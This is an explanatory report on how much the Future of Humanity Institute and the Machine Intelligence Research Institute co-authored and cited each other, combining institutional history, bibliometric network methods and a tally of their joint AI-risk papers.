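# Co-authorship and Citation Between the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

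## What were FHI and MIRI, and what did each publish?

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at Oxford University from 2005 to 2024. Its members studied large questions about humanity's future, including human extinction, the ethics of new technologies and, increasingly, artificial intelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American non-profit, founded in 2000 under another name and now based in Berkeley, California. It has always focused on machines more intelligent than people. The two small organisations produced much of the early research on the risks of advanced AI.

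Researchers at FHI and MIRI wrote some papers together and argued on the same blogs. It is therefore unclear whether their writings are two independent bodies of work or one, which affects how much weight a reader should give to the conclusions they share.

### The Future of Humanity Institute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005. The fullest history is *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* by Anders Sandberg (2024), a long-time member who warns that his account is neither unbiased nor complete. Its dates and counts are probably more reliable than his judgments of the institute's influence.

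FHI began as a three-year project with money from James Martin, who also funded the Oxford school that housed it. Its first major project was an EU-funded study of human enhancement, the use of drugs, genetics or devices to raise people's abilities. With only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, the institute produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and 5 books between November 2005 and July 2007. Sandberg concedes that a fair amount of this may have been written to satisfy grants. Money was short and outside faculty members sat on the panels that appointed staff, so researchers felt strong pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise as academic.

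That pressure is evident in the Future of Humanity Institute's own publication list, which includes many articles in established journals such as *Ethics*, *Analysis*, *Nature* and *Risk Analysis*. Their subjects range from memory drugs and pandemics to the apparent absence of alien civilisations. Oxford University Press published several of the institute's main books, including *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) and *Human Enhancement* (2009). The list is an imperfect measure of output because it includes work that members did before FHI existed, such as Sandberg's computer models of memory, and repeats some items.

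The Future of Humanity Institute published a series of technical reports for papers that its *Archived Papers* page describes as "too brief, technical, or far from the mainstream interest" for a journal. The page preserves 26 of these reports, dated 2008 to 2024. Some were neither brief nor obscure, including Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation (copying a brain's functional structure into software), which helped to start a small research field.

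FHI's members thought about AI from the start, but it became a main subject only around 2011. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). FHI held its first conference on AI in January 2011 and hired two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012. Many AI practitioners doubted that AI safety contained any real science, and FHI's researchers responded by publishing regularly at AI conferences. In 2017 FHI started a programme on AI governance, which became its largest team and left the university in 2021.

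At its peak, shortly before the pandemic, FHI had around 40 staff. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze FHI's fundraising and hiring from 2020 and announced in late 2023 that it would not renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg blames the faculty's bureaucracy for most of this, though he admits that FHI put too little effort into university politics.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

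Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* entry. Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who became its best-known writer, at first assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He gave up that assumption, and around 2003 the institute turned to the problem of building a very capable machine whose goals do not lead to disaster. He called this Friendly AI, and most researchers now call it alignment.

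The present name dates from 30 January 2013. In December 2012 the institute had sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to an unrelated organisation called Singularity University, and as MIRI (2013) explained, it agreed to change its name so that people would stop confusing the two. (The name MIRI is used below for all periods.)

The Singularity Institute shifted its focus to research around the time it changed its name to MIRI. In its *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), it announced "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research", because its community of supporters was now large enough to supply qualified researchers. MIRI's *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013) also described a recent shift from "movement-building" to technical research. Building a community had taken up much of the institute's effort for several years before 2013, which complicates MIRI's later summary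 (2025) that technical research was its main focus from 2000 to about 2022.

MIRI's own publication list has 118 articles. Sorted by the list's year headings, they fall like this:

| Years | Articles | Main kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 2001–2012 | 31 | Working papers, conference papers and book chapters on machine ethics and the prospects of AI |
| 2013–2016 | 65 | Technical reports and papers in logic, probability and decision theory, with some surveys and forecasts |
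| 2017–2021 | 15 | Decision theory, learning theory and alignment |
| 2022–2023 | 0 | None |
| 2024–2025 | 7 | AI governance |

More than half of the total dates from four years, during which MIRI issued 30 numbered technical reports. FHI added fewer than that to its own series in sixteen years.

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues, is an example of MIRI's mathematical work. Ordinary probability theory assumes a reasoner that already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, which no real reasoner does. Garrabrant and his colleagues give an algorithm that assigns probabilities to statements in a formal language and refines them over time. They treat each statement as a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and its probability as the share's price. Roughly, they count the reasoning as good if no efficiently computable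 trading strategy that risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits against those prices. Other MIRI papers of the period study programs that cooperate after reading one another's code, and agents that accept being switched off. A 2015 paper on the latter topic, called corrigibility, had an FHI co-author.

Only twelve of MIRI's 118 articles are listed with a published journal version, whereas FHI produced 40 journal papers in its first two years. Six of the twelve are also on FHI's list.

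MIRI announced in 2024 that it was changing course again. According to its *Research* page, alignment research at MIRI and elsewhere had gone too slowly and was extremely unlikely to succeed in time. MIRI (2024) set out the new objective in a strategy post: to convince the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems, worldwide. MIRI now has a communications team that addresses the public, and the team's main product has been Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) newsletter introduced a daily AI news service. MIRI still does alignment research on a small scale.

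A second team writes papers on governance. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose halting dangerous advances in AI while leaving current, safe applications in use. Much of the team's later work concerns how to enforce such an agreement. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), Aaron Scher examines how governments could check that nobody is doing forbidden research. Peter Barnett, in *The Closing Window* (2026), analyses developments, such as the spread of AI hardware, that could make restrictions unworkable if governments wait too long. These are two of six papers the team prepared for a workshop in Seoul in July 2026. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the other four, which are more technical. One tests whether developers could escape regulation by spreading a training run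 over many small clusters, and another, which won a best-paper award, shows how an auditor could reproduce a model's outputs exactly. As of early December 2026, MIRI's newest posts include short memos on AI agents that might operate outside human control and on Chinese statements about AI governance.

FHI closed in the same year that MIRI announced its shift to policy, and MIRI had listed no articles for the two years before that. The two institutes were both publishing AI research from 2005 to about 2021. MIRI published its governance papers after FHI's governance team had left Oxford, so the two institutes worked on that subject at different times.

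### Overcoming Bias and LessWrong

The publication lists leave out most of what the two groups wrote online. In November 2006 FHI started Overcoming Bias, a group blog on rationality and the study of the future, which later became the personal blog of the economist Robin Hanson, an FHI research associate. According to Sandberg, LessWrong, a public forum about reasoning and AI, grew partly out of that blog. MIRI came to publish regularly on LessWrong. By the end of 2012 MIRI counted more than 30 research papers, which agrees with the 31 on its present list, and "dozens more original research articles" on the forum.

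Researchers from Oxford and California shared an informal outlet, the blog Overcoming Bias, years before many of them wrote papers together. In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky used it for a long debate on whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly. Yudkowsky thought it could, while Hanson, the FHI associate, doubted it, so a shared outlet should not be taken as a sign of shared opinion. MIRI collected the posts as a book in 2013.

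Some of FHI's philosophy also started on the blog. Bostrom used it to propose that someone unsure which moral theory is correct could imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability, and let the delegates bargain. Toby Newberry and Toby Ord developed the idea in a 2021 FHI technical report. FHI members also wrote on LessWrong, and Sandberg quotes a comment in which one of them defends the institute's scattered research on the grounds that "we have to chase academic funding pots". The institutes could share ideas through such posts and comments long before citing them in papers, so a count of formal citations will miss some of the exchange.

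### Why independence matters

If FHI and MIRI both conclude that a superintelligent machine would be dangerous by default, their agreement may count as two pieces of evidence or only one, depending on whether the groups are independent. Here, two groups are independent on a claim if, once we know whether the claim is true, learning one group's verdict does not help us predict the other's.

An example with invented numbers shows how much independence matters. Suppose a reader gives a claim a 20% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that a careful group endorses claims of this kind 60% of the time when they are true and 20% of the time when they are false. One endorsement multiplies the odds by 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, raising them to 3 to 4, or about 43%. An endorsement from a second, independent group with the same record triples the odds again, to 9 to 4, or about 69%. If the second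 group only repeats the first, the reader should stay at 43%.

Real groups fall somewhere in between. If the second group copies the first group half the time and judges for itself otherwise, the chance that both endorse the claim is 0.6 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.48 if it is true, and 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.12 if it is false. The ratio is 4, which leaves the reader at even odds. With these numbers, copying half the time removes most of the value of the second opinion.

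FHI's researchers studied a commercial version of this problem. The reinsurance company Amlin came to them worried that insurers across the industry relied on the same few imperfect catastrophe models. Sharing a model creates a hidden correlation between firms that look separate, so they can all be wrong at once. Sandberg and his colleagues looked for ways to make the industry's models more diverse.

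A shared argument about AI or a shared funder could have the same effect as the shared model. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, became FHI's most important source of money, with grants of £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. By July 2022 it had also given MIRI more than $14.7 million. If a funder prefers groups that already take AI risk seriously, agreement among the groups it supports is less surprising and less informative.

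Borrowing an idea doesn't make it false, and influence is not the same as copying. A researcher who tries hard to break another group's argument and fails has added evidence, even though the argument came from elsewhere. Links between FHI and MIRI therefore show where dependence is possible, but not what each group did with the ideas it received. Critics of the field appeal to independence when they describe the agreement as an echo, and its defenders do so when they point to separate groups that reached the same worry.

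## How can one measure whether two literatures form one cluster or two?

Bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, treats a literature as a network whose points are authors or works. A cluster is a group of points with more links among them than expected by chance. Whether FHI and MIRI form one cluster or two depends on what counts as a link. Researchers use four main kinds of link, and two groups can look close by one measure but distant by another.

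### Four kinds of link

A co-authorship link joins two people who have written a paper together, so it measures collaboration. In *Who is the best connected scientist?*, Newman mapped such links among physicists, biomedical researchers and computer scientists. He thinks most co-authors know each other, except on very large projects.

A direct citation runs from a work to an earlier work in its reference list. It measures acknowledged use and goes in one direction, so an Oxford book can cite a Californian report without anyone in California citing Oxford.

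Co-citation links two works when later works cite both, so it measures how later authors group them. A new paper has no co-citation links until someone cites it, which is why *A comparison of citation-based clustering and topic modeling for science mapping* (2023) recommends the method mainly for older papers.

Bibliographic coupling links two works by the sources they both cite, so later citations of those works can't change the link. According to *Complex Systems Science* (2012), coupling lets an analyst study a research community "as it builds itself".

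Co-citation and coupling both come from the same table of direct citations. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *StatCite*, a citation dataset for statistics, write A(i, j) = 1 if work i cites work j, and 0 if it does not. Then:

- The co-citation strength of i and j is the sum of A(k, i) × A(k, j) over all works k, which is the number of works that cite both.
- The coupling strength of i and j is the sum of A(i, k) × A(j, k) over all works k, which is the number of references they share.

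Suppose an Oxford group writes papers O1 and O2, and a Californian group writes papers C1 and C2. No paper has authors from both groups. O2 cites O1, C2 cites C1, and all four papers cite the same old textbook. The groups form two clusters when measured by co-authorship or direct citation between the papers, but one when measured by bibliographic coupling, because every Oxford paper shares a source with every Californian one. A later survey that cites both O1 and C1 would also link the groups by co-citation, even if their members had never heard of each other.

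Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found a milder difference of this sort in real data. They used keywords to assign 6,442 conference papers on AI safety and AI ethics, and the people who wrote them, to a camp. In the network of authors, 83.1% of links stayed within a camp. They also built a network of papers, linking any two that shared an author. In that network, one person who writes a paper with each camp can connect two whole sets of papers, and only 71.2% of links stayed within a camp.

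Klavans and Boyack (2015), in *Which type of citation analysis generates the most accurate taxonomy*, compared the three citation-based links by grouping scientific papers with each one and checking how well the groups kept together the references of articles that cite at least 100 works. Direct citation did best. But they aimed to sort science by topic, and a method that does this well won't necessarily detect which group influenced which.

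### Modularity

Newman and Girvan (2004), in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, introduced the most widely used score for a proposed division of a network, called modularity:

Q = Σ [L/m − (d/2m)²]

- Σ means that one works out the bracket for each proposed cluster and adds the results.
- m is the number of links in the whole network.
- L is the number of links with both ends inside the cluster.
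- d is the number of link ends inside the cluster. To find it, count each member's links and add up the counts.

L/m is the share of all links that lie inside the cluster, and (d/2m)² is roughly the share expected there by chance. A network with m links has 2m link ends, and the cluster holds a fraction d/2m of them. If someone cut every link and rejoined the ends at random, the probability that a given link had both ends in the cluster would be about (d/2m) × (d/2m).

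Now take an invented example of two groups of four authors. Within each group, everyone has written with everyone else, which makes six links per group and twelve in all. A further k links run between the groups, so m = 12 + k. Each group has 12 link ends from its own six links and k from the links across, so d = 12 + k as well. That makes d/2m exactly one half for each group, and

Q = 2 × [6/(12 + k) − 1/4] = 12/(12 + k) − 1/2.

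| Links across (k) | All links (m) | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 13 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 15 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.25 |
| 12 | 24 | 0.00 |
| 16 (everyone linked) | 28 | −0.07 |

McDiarmid and Skerman (2025) show in *Modularity and random graphs* that a division into two clusters can never score above 0.5. The score in the last row is slightly negative because the network is small. Rejoining link ends at random would sometimes link authors to themselves, which can't happen in a real network, so the chance term is a little too large.

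Newman and Girvan illustrated these scores with a karate club that split into two clubs after a quarrel over fees. A researcher had recorded the members' friendships in the 1970s, shortly before the split. Dividing the members into two groups gave a Q of about 0.4, and the groups matched the actual split almost perfectly. The invented example has a similar score when one link connects its two groups. Fortunato and Barthélemy report in *Resolution limit in community detection* that analysts usually read a score above 0.3 or 0.4 as clear evidence of clusters.

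That reading is risky for sparse networks, in which most people have few links. McDiarmid and Skerman prove that a large random network with an average of one link per point or fewer will almost certainly have some division with a score close to 1, although it has no real communities. *Emergence of network communities driven by local rules* (2025) reports that a program searching for the highest Q found at least two clusters in every network of ten or more points, both before and after the links were shuffled at random.

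An analyst therefore needs to compare the score with what chance produces. Roytburg and Miller did this both by assigning the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random to the same authors and by rewiring the links while keeping each author's number of links the same. Shuffling labels suits the question about FHI and MIRI, because the institutes fix the labels in advance. There are 35 ways to divide the eight authors in the invented example into two groups of four. As long as fewer than six links connect the two original groups, the original division scores higher than the other 34, so a random division would match it only about 3% of the time. With five links between the groups, Q is only 0.21, so a weak division can still be unlikely to arise by chance.

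If a program has searched for the best division, shuffling labels is too easy a test, because almost any division found by searching will beat a random one. A fair test compares the division's score with the best score that the same program can find in random networks.

The best division also need not follow the institutes. In *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks*, Peel, Larremore and Clauset (2016) argue against treating labels attached to people as a network's true communities, since nobody knows what the true communities of a real network are. Researchers at FHI and MIRI might, for example, divide more naturally into mathematicians and philosophers. A low score for the institute labels would then show that the institutes are not the main division, but it wouldn't show that the literature forms one cluster.

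### Connected networks and merged clusters

A network forms a single connected component if one can get from any point to any other by following links. This is a much weaker condition than being a single cluster. In the example, one joint paper by two people connects the two groups, but Q is still 0.42. Large components are also normal. In the databases Newman studied, the largest component in each held between 57% and 93% of all authors.

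Bridging authors are the people who make such connections. Researchers usually find them by measuring betweenness, the number of shortest paths between pairs of people that pass through a given person. In the example with one link across, every path between the groups runs through the same two people. Roytburg and Miller found that 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics passed through the best-connected 1% of authors, and concluded that the contact between the fields was fragile. But the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the labels, so most of the concentration comes from the general shape of the network rather than the divide between safety and ethics. The same caution applies to FHI and MIRI, because most paths in almost any co-authorship network will pass through a few busy people.

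A different error arises when a map covers a whole field. Fortunato and Barthélemy showed that the division with the highest Q can merge groups that are plainly separate, a problem they call the resolution limit. In their example, 30 groups of five people form a ring. Everyone is linked to everyone else in their group, and a single link joins each group to the next. The obvious division into 30 clusters has a Q of 0.876, but pairing neighbouring groups raises it to 0.888, so a program that maximises Q would report 15 clusters.

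This happens because the number of links expected by chance between two small groups falls as the network grows. In the example with one link across, each group has 13 link ends, so the expected number in a network of m links is about 13 × 13/2m. When the two groups make up the whole network, m is 13 and the expected number is 6.5, far more than the one link that exists. If the same eight people appear on a map of a larger field, with no links to anyone else, the expected number drops below one once the map has 85 links. A single joint paper between the groups then exceeds the number expected by chance, and the best division merges them. As a rule of thumb, Fortunato and Barthélemy find that two groups with one link between them are at risk of being merged when each has fewer than about √(m/2) internal links.

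A map of all AI safety research could thus put FHI and MIRI in one cluster mainly because the map is large, or because of one mistaken record. McDiarmid and Skerman note that if the only link between two groups were an error, removing it would separate them again, although Q would hardly change. For small institutes, it is safer to check each joint paper by hand.

### How much each paper should weigh

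So far every link has counted equally. Under this method, called full counting, a paper with n authors creates n(n − 1)/2 links, so a few papers with very long author lists can dominate a map. Perianes-Rodriguez, Waltman and van Eck studied 1.28 million papers from 750 universities in *Constructing bibliometric networks* (2016). Papers involving more than 20 universities made up 0.05% of the total but produced 62% of the links, and the map looked like one mass. When they instead used fractional counting, which gives every university the same total weight for each paper it helped to write, those papers' share fell to 4% and the universities separated into largely national groups.

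Newman had proposed the same weighting for individual authors. Each pair of authors on a paper with n authors gets a weight of 1/(n − 1), and the weights add up over all their joint papers. If two people wrote three papers together, and those papers have two, three and four authors, their tie has a weight of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 11/6. For any one author, the weights from a single paper sum to 1, as if the author divided their time equally among the co-authors. Newman admits that this is a rough approximation.

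A 2026 map of 200 AI safety papers uses Newman's name for a different weight, 1/√(n − 1), which gives papers with many authors much more influence than Newman's own weight does. The table shows the total weight that one paper adds to the network under each method.

| Authors on the paper | Full counting | 1/√(n − 1) | Newman's 1/(n − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 45 | 15 | 5 |
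| 50 | 1,225 | 175 | 25 |

The choice of weight can change the answer. Suppose that the two groups of four from the earlier example, with no links across and Q = 0.50, then all sign one paper together. Using weights in place of numbers of links, Q falls to 0.10 with full counting, 0.23 with the square root and 0.36 with Newman's weight. One report with many signatures would therefore turn two clusters into nearly one under full counting, but not under Newman's weight. Newman's weight seems the best choice here, because signing a long author list requires little contact with most of the other people on it.

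Coupling has a similar problem with widely cited references. Under full counting, Perianes-Rodriguez and colleagues found that a crystallography journal was the seventh closest journal to *Scientometrics*, which publishes studies of science itself. The connection came entirely from ten works that both journals had cited. Fractional counting gives less weight to references that many papers share, and it moved the crystallography journal down to 1,674th place. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) uses fractional counting for this reason. Fractional counting matters for FHI and MIRI too, since almost everyone who writes about AI risk cites the same few famous books.

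### What the databases miss

Much of the relevant writing is grey literature: technical reports, working papers and forum posts that scholarly databases cover poorly. OpenAlex, a free database, accepts many more types of document than Scopus, a commercial one, but Borrego and Urbano (2025), in *OpenAlex*, found that 64% of OpenAlex records list no references. OpenAlex also drops any reference to a work that it doesn't index, while Scopus keeps such a reference as a secondary entry, even though the cited work has no full record.

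If an Oxford paper cites a MIRI report that OpenAlex lacks, the link between the institutes is lost. So is the coupling between papers from both institutes that cite the same missing forum post. Links within MIRI are lost too, so the gaps don't always make the institutes look further apart, but they do make MIRI look smaller and less connected than it was, because so much of its work appeared as reports and posts. Even datasets built only from journals have similar gaps. Deng and colleagues collected 189,101 articles and ignored references to anything outside the collection, which left about a sixth of the articles with no citation links.

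Records of where authors worked are even less reliable. Lovakov and Sterligov (2026), in *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications*, chose journals for which the two databases held almost the same number of papers, and found that OpenAlex had 6.8% fewer links between papers and German institutions than Scopus. The databases also differ in what they count as part of a university. OpenAlex takes its list of sub-units from a public registry, while Scopus lets each organisation add its own, down to a single laboratory, and many never do. A Scopus search for Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich returns 202,000 documents without the sub-units and 239,000 with them. FHI was a small unit inside Oxford, so a search for "University of Oxford" would return far too many papers, and a search for the institute might miss many of its own.

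Some authors have two affiliations, and databases sometimes record only one. *The prevalence and impact of university affiliation discrepancies* (2021) lists a missing second affiliation among four common types of error. For FHI and MIRI, this error could hide the people who connected them. Counting joint papers could also overstate collaboration, because someone with posts at both institutes could write a "joint" paper alone. That paper would show that the institutes shared a member, but not that two people had worked together.

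Research associates also complicate the count, because they have a formal tie to an institute but may not work there. Counting them would make Hanson's debate with Yudkowsky a joint work of the two institutes. It is better to count only people who worked at an institute, and to list separately any papers that would be joint only if associates were included.

People cite work for many reasons, including to reject it. Tahamtan and Bornmann (2019), in *What Do Citation Counts Measure?*, reviewed 41 studies of citing. One classed only 3.4% of 496 passages citing a well-known management paper as critical. Another put 30% of 345 passages from engineering journals in the category "criticize". The fields and definitions differed, so neither figure gives a general rate. A citation is good evidence that an author knew of a work, but one has to read the passage to learn what the author thought of it.

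### Reference share

Because databases cover these institutes so badly, a count by hand from the works themselves is more trustworthy. Reference share is the fraction of a work's AI-related references that people at the other institute wrote. For an Oxford book the other institute is MIRI, and for a MIRI paper it is FHI. The counting rule is:

1. Count each work in the reference list once, however often the text cites it. Reports and forum posts count the same as journal articles.
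2. Keep the works that are about AI, including work on logic or decision theory for artificial agents. Judge by the title, then by the abstract. If neither settles the matter, leave the work out.
3. Of these, count the works with at least one author who worked at the other institute when the work appeared. Research associates do not qualify.
4. Divide the second count by the first. Joint papers are included, but state how many there are, so that readers can remove them.

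Suppose an Oxford book has 200 references, 80 of them about AI, and 12 of those 80 have a MIRI author. Its reference share is 12/80, or 15%. Dividing by all 200 references would give 6%, but that figure would depend on how much the book says about other subjects.

A reference share also needs a baseline. In a year when MIRI's staff had written a tenth of the available literature on AI risk, a 10% share would show no special attention to MIRI. Nobody has an exact count of that literature, but the share of references to the author's own institute, or to a third group working on the same subject, can serve as a rough baseline.

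### What each answer would look like

The criteria for each answer are best set before looking at the results. In the table, Q is the modularity of the co-authorship network of people at FHI and MIRI alone, divided by institute and with Newman's weights. The 0.3 threshold follows the usual reading of modularity. The 0.1 threshold is a judgment, and scores between the two would leave the question open.

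| Evidence | One cluster | Two clusters | Two clusters joined by a few bridging authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-authorship | Q below 0.1 | Q above 0.3, with almost no joint papers | Q above 0.3, with a steady trickle of joint papers |
| Authors of joint papers | Many different people from each institute | Hardly anyone | Three people or fewer appear on more than half of them |
| Reference share | About as high as the share for the author's own institute, in both directions | No higher than for a third group on the same subject | Above that level, but mostly because of works by the bridging authors |
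| Co-citation and coupling | Works from the two institutes mix freely | Works from each institute group together | The groups touch mainly at the bridging authors' works |

The second row needs checking against each institute's other papers, because a few people write much of what any small institute publishes. Bridging authors stand out only if the joint papers depend on fewer people than those other papers do.

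The rows may also give conflicting results. Two staffs who seldom wrote together but built on the same few works would form two clusters by co-authorship while sharing one set of sources. The shared sources would matter more than the lack of joint papers in judging whether their conclusions are independent.

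## How many papers did FHI and MIRI researchers write together, and who wrote them?

Researchers at FHI and MIRI wrote about ten papers together, nine of them between 2010 and 2014. Fifteen papers and one book appear on both institutes' publication lists, and MIRI lists two more papers that seem to be by one of its researchers and someone at FHI. But several of these seventeen papers had no author at one of the institutes.

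A joint paper has at least one author who was working at FHI and at least one who was working at MIRI when they wrote it. A cross-listed paper appears on both institutes' lists, for any reason. Of the seventeen papers, ten are joint, three are cross-listed but not joint, and four are unclear.

### Papers that only look joint

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) has two authors, Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong. FHI introduced Armstrong as one of its fellows in a press release. MIRI listed him as a research associate in its 1 June announcement, *New paper* (2016), and described him as a member of both institutes in its 12 June newsletter (MIRI, 2016). Having a MIRI research associate as an author doesn't make a paper joint with MIRI, so this one was a collaboration between FHI and DeepMind.

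*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that people's behaviour alone cannot reveal what they want. Here too, Armstrong listed two affiliations, with FHI as his address and MIRI as a "further affiliation". Sören Mindermann gave an address in Toronto but, according to a footnote, did the work at FHI, so both authors were FHI researchers for this paper. These two papers would count as joint only if Armstrong were treated as a MIRI researcher, since neither involved anyone else from MIRI.

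Ryan Carey wrote *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) alone, so it was not a collaboration between the two institutes' researchers. He acknowledged MIRI's support in the paper, and MIRI introduced him as an assistant research fellow in *New paper* (2017). FHI lists several later papers by him, the first from 2018, the year the conference version of this one came out. He probably moved to Oxford in between, and each institute then listed the paper as its own researcher's work.

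The other doubtful cases are harder to settle. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) lists Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein at MIRI and Jan Leike at the Australian National University. Leike was a research fellow at FHI by 30 June, according to MIRI's *New paper* (2016). If he did the work before he took up that post, as his printed address suggests, the paper counts as joint work only because he had joined FHI by the time it was published.

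MIRI lists *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), a well-known survey of machine learning researchers, but the paper gives no MIRI address. It gives FHI addresses for three of its five authors, Katja Grace, Allan Dafoe and Owain Evans. The other addresses are Yale University and AI Impacts, a forecasting project where Grace also worked. Grace is the most likely reason MIRI lists the paper, because she had written three technical reports for MIRI between 2013 and 2015, but that does not show that she still worked there.

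*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) lists no affiliations for its five authors, only a note that MIRI supported the research. It is fairly clear that the paper had MIRI authors, since Scott Garrabrant was already a regular author of MIRI papers and Evan Hubinger was a MIRI research fellow when the podcast AXRP (2021) interviewed him. FHI's listing suggests that at least one of the other three authors had a position there, but the paper doesn't confirm it.

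The earliest paper, *Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions*, may not count because of its date. Carl Shulman and Armstrong presented it at a conference in 2009, but Sandberg's history puts Armstrong's hiring at FHI in 2011. FHI issued a technical report by Armstrong in 2010, so he had some connection before he was hired, but perhaps not as early as 2009. Issa Rice's *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications* lists no co-author for the paper, probably by mistake, since MIRI names both men.

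### The seventeen papers

The years below are those under which MIRI lists each paper. "Probably" marks an affiliation inferred from an author's other work.

| Year | Paper | Authors and where they worked | On whose list | Joint? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions | Shulman (MIRI), Armstrong (unclear) | MIRI | Unclear |
| 2010 | Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity | Shulman (MIRI), Sandberg (FHI) | MIRI | Yes |
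| 2012 | How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence? | Shulman (probably MIRI), Bostrom (FHI) | Both | Yes |
| 2012 | How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To | Armstrong (FHI), Sotala (probably MIRI) | Both | Yes |
| 2013 | Racing to the Precipice | Armstrong and Bostrom (FHI), Shulman (probably MIRI) | Both | Yes |
| 2014 | The Errors, Insights and Lessons of Famous AI Predictions | Armstrong and Ó hÉigeartaigh (FHI), Sotala (probably MIRI) | Both | Yes |
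| 2014 | The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence | Bostrom (FHI), Yudkowsky (MIRI) | Both | Yes |
| 2014 | Why We Need Friendly AI | Muehlhauser (MIRI), Bostrom (FHI) | Both | Yes |
| 2014 | Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement | Shulman (probably MIRI), Bostrom (FHI) | Both | Yes |
| 2014 | Corrigibility | Soares, Fallenstein and Yudkowsky (MIRI), Armstrong (FHI) | Both | Yes |
| 2016 | A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem | Leike (Australian National University, then FHI), Taylor and Fallenstein (MIRI) | Both | Unclear |
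| 2016 | Safely Interruptible Agents | Orseau (DeepMind), Armstrong (FHI; MIRI associate) | Both | No |
| 2017 | Cheating Death in Damascus | Soares (MIRI), Levinstein (probably FHI) | Both | Yes |
| 2017 | Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework | Carey (MIRI, then probably FHI) | Both | No |
| 2017 | When Will AI Exceed Human Performance? | Grace (FHI and AI Impacts), Salvatier (AI Impacts), Dafoe (FHI and Yale), Zhang (Yale), Evans (FHI) | Both | Unclear |
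| 2018 | Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents | Armstrong (FHI; further affiliation MIRI), Mindermann (FHI, then Toronto) | Both | No |
| 2019 | Risks from Learned Optimization | Hubinger and Garrabrant (MIRI), van Merwijk, Mikulik and Skalse (unclear) | Both | Unclear |

The book on both lists is Armstrong's *Smarter Than Us* (2014). He wrote it alone while at FHI and MIRI published it, so it links the institutes but doesn't count as co-authorship.

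Some affiliations are better documented than others. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a research agenda first released in December 2014, gives MIRI as the address for Soares and Fallenstein. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016) does the same for Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues. These two papers leave little doubt about the affiliations of *Corrigibility*'s MIRI authors. The evidence for Kaj Sotala's affiliation is that MIRI lists six other papers of his, dated 2010 to 2016. For Benjamin Levinstein, it is that FHI lists four other papers of his, from 2015 and 2016.

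Shulman's case matters most because he is the only MIRI author on four of the ten joint papers. MIRI issued working papers by him in 2010, but the only later papers of his that it lists are the three he wrote with Bostrom. If he had left MIRI's staff by 2012, those three would not be joint and the total would fall to seven. MIRI lists them, which suggests that he was still affiliated with it, so they stay in the count.

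### Joint work over time

The table groups MIRI's 118 articles under the same year headings. The last column shows the result of counting all seventeen papers as joint.

| Period | MIRI's articles | Joint | Unclear | Only cross-listed | Joint share | Share with all seventeen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To 2011 | 23 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4% | 9% |
| 2012–2015 | 61 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 13% | 13% |
| 2016–2019 | 24 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4% | 29% |
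| From 2020 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| All years | 118 | 10 | 4 | 3 | 8% | 14% |

Counting every paper makes the institutes look much closer in 2016–2019 than before, while counting only joint papers makes them look further apart. If all three unclear papers turn out to be joint, however, the joint-paper share rises slightly, to 17%. The number of people with ties to both institutes clearly grew in those years, and included Armstrong, an associate, and Carey, a researcher who moved.

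The fall from 13% to 4% could also be luck. If each of MIRI's 24 articles from 2016 to 2019 still had a 13% chance of being joint, at most one would be joint about 16% of the time.

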